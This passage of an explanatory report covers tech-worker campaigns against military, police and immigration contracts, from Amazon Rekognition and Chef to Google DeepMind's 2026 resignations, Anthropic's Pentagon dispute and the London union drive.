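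The FBI's use of Rekognition is the clearest test of Amazon's moratorium. A Justice Department inventory showed in January 2024 that the bureau was using the software to find items such as weapons and nudity in images. For *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium extended to federal agencies. Amazon replied that nothing in the inventory showed a violation, which didn't answer the question. Computer Weekly also found that the phrase "criminal investigations" was not in the announcement of 10 June 2020 but was in Amazon's terms by 26 June.

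A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police, which the company disputes (Biometric Update, *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*). The moratorium does not cover foreign armies. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for face recognition of Palestinians (Hürriyet Daily News, *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*). Within days, an employee group started a new petition against such sales (Saunders 2026, *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*).

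### How one programmer disrupted Chef

Chef, a Seattle software company, did end its immigration contracts after a former employee, Seth Vargo, started a dispute over them. Chef's product automatically sets up and maintains large numbers of servers. Many customers' instructions for it relied on Chef Sugar, a small free library Vargo had written, which their systems fetched from a public repository when needed. In September 2019, Vargo learned that Chef had a contract with ICE worth about $95,000 and deleted the library, causing systems that tried to fetch it to fail.

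Chef restored a copy within hours, which the library's open-source licence allowed. Its chief executive, Barry Crist, at first said it was not appropriate for Chef to choose between government agencies. Four days after the deletion, he reversed himself and said Chef would let its contracts with ICE and CBP expire over the following year. He also said it would donate an amount equal to that year's revenue from the contracts to charities helping affected families.

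The outage was too short to have forced Chef's decision by itself, but it turned an obscure contract into news among the programmers Chef depended on. Crist also cited discussions inside the company, and Chef lost little money by giving up the contracts. Vargo disrupted Chef's business before anyone had agreed to negotiate, which none of the letters at Microsoft, Amazon or Salesforce did.

Few programmers can repeat this, since an open-source licence lets anyone keep using and republishing the code. Yuvi Panda, an engineer at Berkeley, told Broke-Ass Stuart in 2018 that he could have done nothing if a drone strike used software he had written four years earlier. The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke tried to address this with the Hippocratic License, which she published the same month as Vargo's protest and which forbids uses that violate human rights. Many companies avoid software under it because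 the usual definition of open source doesn't allow limits on what software is used for.

### Should engineers or elected governments decide?

Executives mainly appealed to democracy in arguing against the campaigns. Nadella told CNN that Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". He said the decision was not about 50 people, or even 100,000 people, in a company. Smith added that civilian authorities control the American military, and that a company which leaves the market loses its say in how the military uses new technology.

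Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, wrote in the Washington Post in 2019 that immigration was a political problem for elected officials and courts to solve. In a 2020 letter to investors, he wrote that Silicon Valley's engineers know no more than other people about what justice requires. More than 200 Palantir employees had raised concerns about the company's work for ICE, but Palantir renewed the contract. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, argued that the United States needs to keep its lead in AI over other countries and that a hostile technology industry makes that harder.

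Karp is right that writing software gives no one special authority over immigration or war. But a government has to find a willing supplier for a headset or a cloud service, and a company that declines to bid does not overrule voters. Karp's company, Palantir, said in its 2020 stock-market prospectus that it would not work with the Chinese Communist Party, so it also turns away some customers on principle.

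Opinio Juris' *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (2019) made a related objection, that Nadella treated the Army's democratic credentials as a reason not to consider how it would use the headset. The article argued that Microsoft was developing a new product to make soldiers more lethal, not withholding an existing one, and that a developer still has to think about how its product will be used when the customer is democratic. It acknowledged that the headset might help soldiers tell civilians from combatants.

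Smith accepted part of the workers' case. He wrote that employees who did not want to work on a project could look for another job within Microsoft, with the company's help. This offer protects employees' consciences only if they know what their work is for, and the HoloLens group said engineers often did not. It also does not meet the demand that the whole company refuse the work. That demand is harder to defend as freedom to choose one's work, because it would also bind colleagues who were happy to take the contract.

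The stronger defence of the collective demand is that democratic control was not working well. Voters and legislators cannot supervise contracts they do not know about. The public learned from records the ACLU released how Amazon was marketing Rekognition to police, and in its 2019 letter the coalition complained that Amazon had refused to give Congress even basic information about its government customers. Smith and Amazon both said the law should settle these questions. More than seven years after the Amazon letter, Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, was still reporting on a bill that would require federal agencies to get Congress's explicit permission for biometric systems. Weak oversight gives employees a good reason to publicise a contract and object to it, but less reason to expect the final say.

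Nadella's remark about numbers also raises the question of whom the signers spoke for. Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2020. About a quarter felt negative about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and the rest were split almost evenly between positive and neutral. Respondents were more willing to work on projects with a humanitarian purpose.

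Objections to military AI work are stronger when it involves weapons. Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and found that the researchers overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but minded military logistics much less. In a 2022 study by the research organisation RAND, almost a third of the respondents at three large Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. The JEDI letter's objection to building anything for war was therefore probably a minority view, though one held by many more workers than signed such letters. Neither survey measured opinion on ICE.

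### The letters of 2026

In January 2026, federal immigration agents killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and the campaigns against ICE contracts returned. Executives and ordinary employees signed an open letter at ICEout.tech calling on large technology companies to cancel their contracts with the agency. Levi's *Corporate Targets for Tech Worker Activism Against ICE* reports that more than 1,000 workers at Google and more than 1,000 at Salesforce signed their own letters. At Salesforce, that was well above the number who signed in 2018.

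Gary Levi, a TWC organiser giving a personal view, wrote that the first wave had "no effect on corporate policy". That is true of the large companies' contracts. Microsoft, GitHub and Salesforce kept theirs, and Amazon kept Palantir as a customer. Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong, because Chef gave up its contracts and Salesforce created an ethics office, although Salesforce employees were protesting again eight years later, this time over ICE. Amazon's moratorium is a lasting change of policy, but it concerns police departments, and other people did more to bring it about.

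Levi gives several reasons for the failure. Many people stopped paying attention once Trump left office, although Biden continued much of his deportation policy. Organisers had also trusted executives' professed values and asked politely, which describes the Salesforce letter well. Chief executives could also say that they had no choice, because they might lose all their federal business if they dropped ICE. Levi doubts how true this is but thinks the claim discourages employees.

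Levi therefore suggests that workers also press their employers to stop serving ICE's private contractors, since a company can drop those customers without confronting the government. Palantir is the obvious target, but Levi calculates that at least ten other contractors received more money from ICE in fiscal year 2025. The largest, CSI Aviation, runs deportation flights. Avelo, a small commercial airline that had also been flying for ICE, gave up its contract in January 2026 after protests.

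## Can AI workers still refuse military work?

AI workers can still refuse military work, but they risk more than Google's staff did in 2018. Google began to take a harder line about a year after it gave up Project Maven.

### Firings and closed forums at Google

In August 2019 about 1,500 Google employees signed a petition asking the company not to work for CBP, the border agency. In November Google fired four employees, including Rebecca Rivers, who had helped organise the petition. The company accused them of searching for and sharing internal information they did not need for their jobs. In December Google fired a fifth employee, Kathryn Spiers, after she wrote a browser notification telling colleagues they had a legal right to organise.

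A year later, prosecutors at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, accused Google of illegally spying on and firing workers. Google eventually settled with the former employees on confidential terms, so the board never ruled on whether the law protects workers who protest against one of their employer's customers.

Organising inside Google also became harder. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had learnt from the campaign against it. The company shut down many mailing lists and the internal social network where Maven's opponents had first described the project to their colleagues. Layoffs gave people another reason to keep quiet. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and Nolan thinks cost-cutting across the industry has weakened employees' influence.

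In response, the organisers launched the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021 with the Communications Workers of America. It began with a little over 200 members and admitted contractors as well as employees. It is a minority union, so Google has no duty to negotiate with it as the representative of the whole workforce. It can publicise grievances and help members bring legal complaints, but it could not have bargained over a Pentagon contract.

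### Two campaigns over Israel

The same year, Google and Amazon took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Hundreds of employees at the two companies objected in an anonymous open letter, and a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid formed around their demand to cancel the contract. On 16 April 2024, its members occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in all. The company said all of them had taken part in the disruption, while the campaign said some had only been nearby.

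A month later, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of the staff at the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter to its leaders. The letter asked them to find out whether armed forces were using DeepMind's technology through Google Cloud, and to cut off their access if so. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised the founders that their technology would not go to military or surveillance uses. Google replied to the letter that Nimbus was not aimed at classified or military work involving weapons or intelligence. Google kept the Nimbus contract despite the sit-ins and the letter.

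Google and Amazon may have had little freedom to meet their workers' demands. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the Nimbus contract forbids them from suspending Israel's access, even if the government breaks their usual terms of service.

The parallel campaign at Microsoft, No Azure for Apartheid, achieved more, but Microsoft fired some of its members. Two lost their jobs in October 2024 after they held a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and others in 2025 for interrupting company events. Under pressure from the campaign, Microsoft commissioned a review, and in May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

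On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a second review nine days later. Protesters then camped at its headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, and Microsoft fired several more of them. On 25 September Smith announced that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, and he credited the Guardian's reporting. The rest of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military continued.

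The press investigation seems to have mattered more than the protests. More than a year of worker pressure had led to a review that cleared the company, but Microsoft acted within seven weeks of the article, which gave it specific evidence that a customer was breaking its terms. The effects of the investigation and the protests are hard to separate completely, because the reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. Some employees probably had more effect by leaking than others had by occupying an office. The protests also made it harder for Microsoft to ignore the story. Microsoft was free to enforce its own terms, unlike Google and Amazon under Nimbus.

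### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Early in 2026 an AI company itself, Anthropic, refused the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose and gives the developer no veto. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was willing to sell to the military but wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using its products within six months.

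Anthropic has had mixed results in court. In August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

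On 27 February, at the height of the dispute, workers from several large technology companies issued a joint statement urging their employers to reject the Pentagon's terms. The TWC's organisers had called for such an industry-wide refusal in 2018, and this time one developer had already refused. The other companies did not follow, and OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI soon agreed to the terms. OpenAI's staff and customers reacted so strongly that at least one senior employee resigned, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of the contract.

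### Google's classified agreement

When news leaked in April that Google was about to sign as well, nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal. Google signed the deal anyway. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Beatrice Nolan. The Maven letter had drawn nearly five times as many, from a workforce about half the size.

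Fear of losing one's job is only part of the explanation. In July more than 4,500 Google employees signed a petition for the company to offer voluntary departures before any layoffs and to guarantee severance pay, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). Google's staff will evidently still sign a petition in large numbers, at least when their own jobs are at stake. Many may not have known about the Pentagon deal. The DeepMind researcher said that Google had never clearly told staff it was negotiating the contract, and that some had not heard of the letter either.

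Google accepted "any lawful use" terms for its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The contract states that the technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, but legal experts told Fortune that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent lawful government uses.

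"Lawful" uses of AI can still include surveillance of citizens. Several US laws restrict it, but government agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system combine it into detailed profiles. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave at least some guarantee against this, while Google's gave none. He also cautioned that OpenAI had published a smaller part of its contract, so the rest might weaken that guarantee.

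Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and intends to continue. The memo discussed responsible AI and military partnerships but did not acknowledge the new agreement. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has maintained that Google's AI principles "haven't changed", according to Turner in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. This is hard to accept because Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025. A better argument for Google is that a firm that refuses these terms now risks losing much more than one contract, as Anthropic's case shows.

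### Three resignations

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop the deal. He first became uneasy about Google's links to companies that supply immigration enforcement after federal officers killed people in January. He then asked for help from well-known AI researchers at a conference and from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Senior managers assured Turner that Google would not give in.

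Turner also wrote limits and oversight rules for government AI contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review them. By his account, nobody at Google evaluated them before the company signed. He published his reasons for leaving on 15 July. He anticipated the objection that the Pentagon would have rejected his rules anyway. Its treatment of Anthropic makes that likely, though blacklisting two leading developers would have been harder than blacklisting one.

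Sofia Liguori resigned in October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids and began to doubt her employer when she learned about Nimbus (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the classified agreement. This was a work refusal of sorts, but it could last only as long as her leave. A third DeepMind researcher, Andreas Kirsch, also resigned.

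Liguori also published her employment contract, which barred her from criticising DeepMind for the rest of her life. She found no other leading AI company with such a strict clause. Other DeepMind staff took up the issue, and Google said it would ease the terms for new employees, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026). By December the company was also considering changes to existing contracts, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Liguori's resignation thus led to a concession on free speech within weeks, but the military contract did not change.

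### Present wars and future systems

Biddle contrasts Liguori, whose concern was the present, with researchers who have left AI companies because they fear AI could one day turn against humanity. Liguori did not want to help kill people or build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Many of the 2018 protesters would have described their objections in similar terms.

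AI-safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced systems under human control, have a different reason to object. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune pointed out that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. He worried more that if companies get used to handing over general-purpose models with few constraints, they will find it very hard to tighten the terms once the models are more capable. Turner, who researches AI safety, objected that Google had given up any veto and agreed to modify its safety filters on request.

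The two groups can sign the same letter because both want people to supervise what the military does with AI, and Google's contract guarantees very little supervision. Liguori complained that DeepMind's military contracts did not require enough human control over decisions to kill. But a contract with stronger oversight might divide them. Turner argues that Google could work with Western democracies without accepting every demand the Trump administration makes, so he would presumably accept some military work under enforceable limits. Liguori's resignation letter makes a much broader objection that better oversight would not address, calling the race to deploy general-purpose AI in today's society "a net evil".

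### The union drive at DeepMind

In London, DeepMind employees are trying to gain a say without having to resign. Their campaign began largely over the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the laboratory voted on whether to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with the union. Of those who voted, 98% were in favour, according to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The vote was limited to union members and did not include DeepMind's staff as a whole (Fortune, 2026).

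On 20 May Google turned down the recognition request from the CWU and a second union, Unite, but offered to negotiate through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that this opened 20 working days of talks, which the two sides could extend. The talks did not produce recognition. WIRED reported that the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that can impose recognition.

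*Statutory Recognition*, the official guidance for applications received since 30 October, describes the procedure:

1. The unions must show that at least 10% of the workers they want to represent are members. The committee has ten working days to accept or reject the application.
2. The two sides then have 20 working days to agree on exactly which workers the union would represent. If they cannot, the committee decides.
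3. If more than half of those workers are union members, the committee may recognise the union without a ballot. Otherwise the workers vote, and a majority of those voting is enough.

The committee can extend most of these deadlines. On 1 December Steinhorn reported that the vote had not yet taken place and would cover about 1,200 people. If Google disputes which employees belong in the group, the timetable means the ballot will probably not take place until 2027. If the unions lost, they could not apply again for substantially the same group for three years.

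The organisers want a collective agreement that lets staff refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, such as technology for automated killing or indiscriminate surveillance. DeepMind replies that the unions may bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays. The guidance largely supports the company, since recognition through the committee gives a right to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining only on those three subjects. So even if the unions win the ballot, Google could lawfully decline to discuss a right to refuse, and staff would need another way to persuade it.

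DeepMind's workers may have some leverage. According to Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to the organisers, the laboratory's researchers are hard to replace and it has not laid anyone off in years. Liguori told her that AI companies could not withstand a strike, though she did not think one was close. British law protects strikes over terms of employment but not purely political ones. In 1977 the Court of Appeal stopped broadcasting staff from blocking the transmission of a football final to apartheid South Africa. One of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that it might have been a legitimate employment dispute if the staff had demanded a contract clause excusing them from such broadcasts. The DeepMind organisers are asking for a similar clause, though later judges were more sceptical of Denning's suggestion.

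The British procedure also protects the campaign. Once the committee accepts an application, an employer may not dismiss or threaten workers to influence the outcome. If it does and ignores an order to put things right, the committee can recognise the union without a vote.

An American engineer who refuses an assignment has less protection. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff at any time unless a specific law forbids it. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but generally not those who stay at work while declining particular tasks, as Google's Group of Nine did in 2018. Many states protect employees who refuse to break the law, but that is little help to someone who objects to a legal use of AI.

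Religious objectors are in the strongest position, because civil-rights law requires employers to accommodate their beliefs unless the burden is substantial. Federal regulators extend this to moral convictions held as strongly as a religious faith. In 1981, the Supreme Court ruled that Indiana could not deny unemployment benefits to a Jehovah's Witness who quit after his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets.
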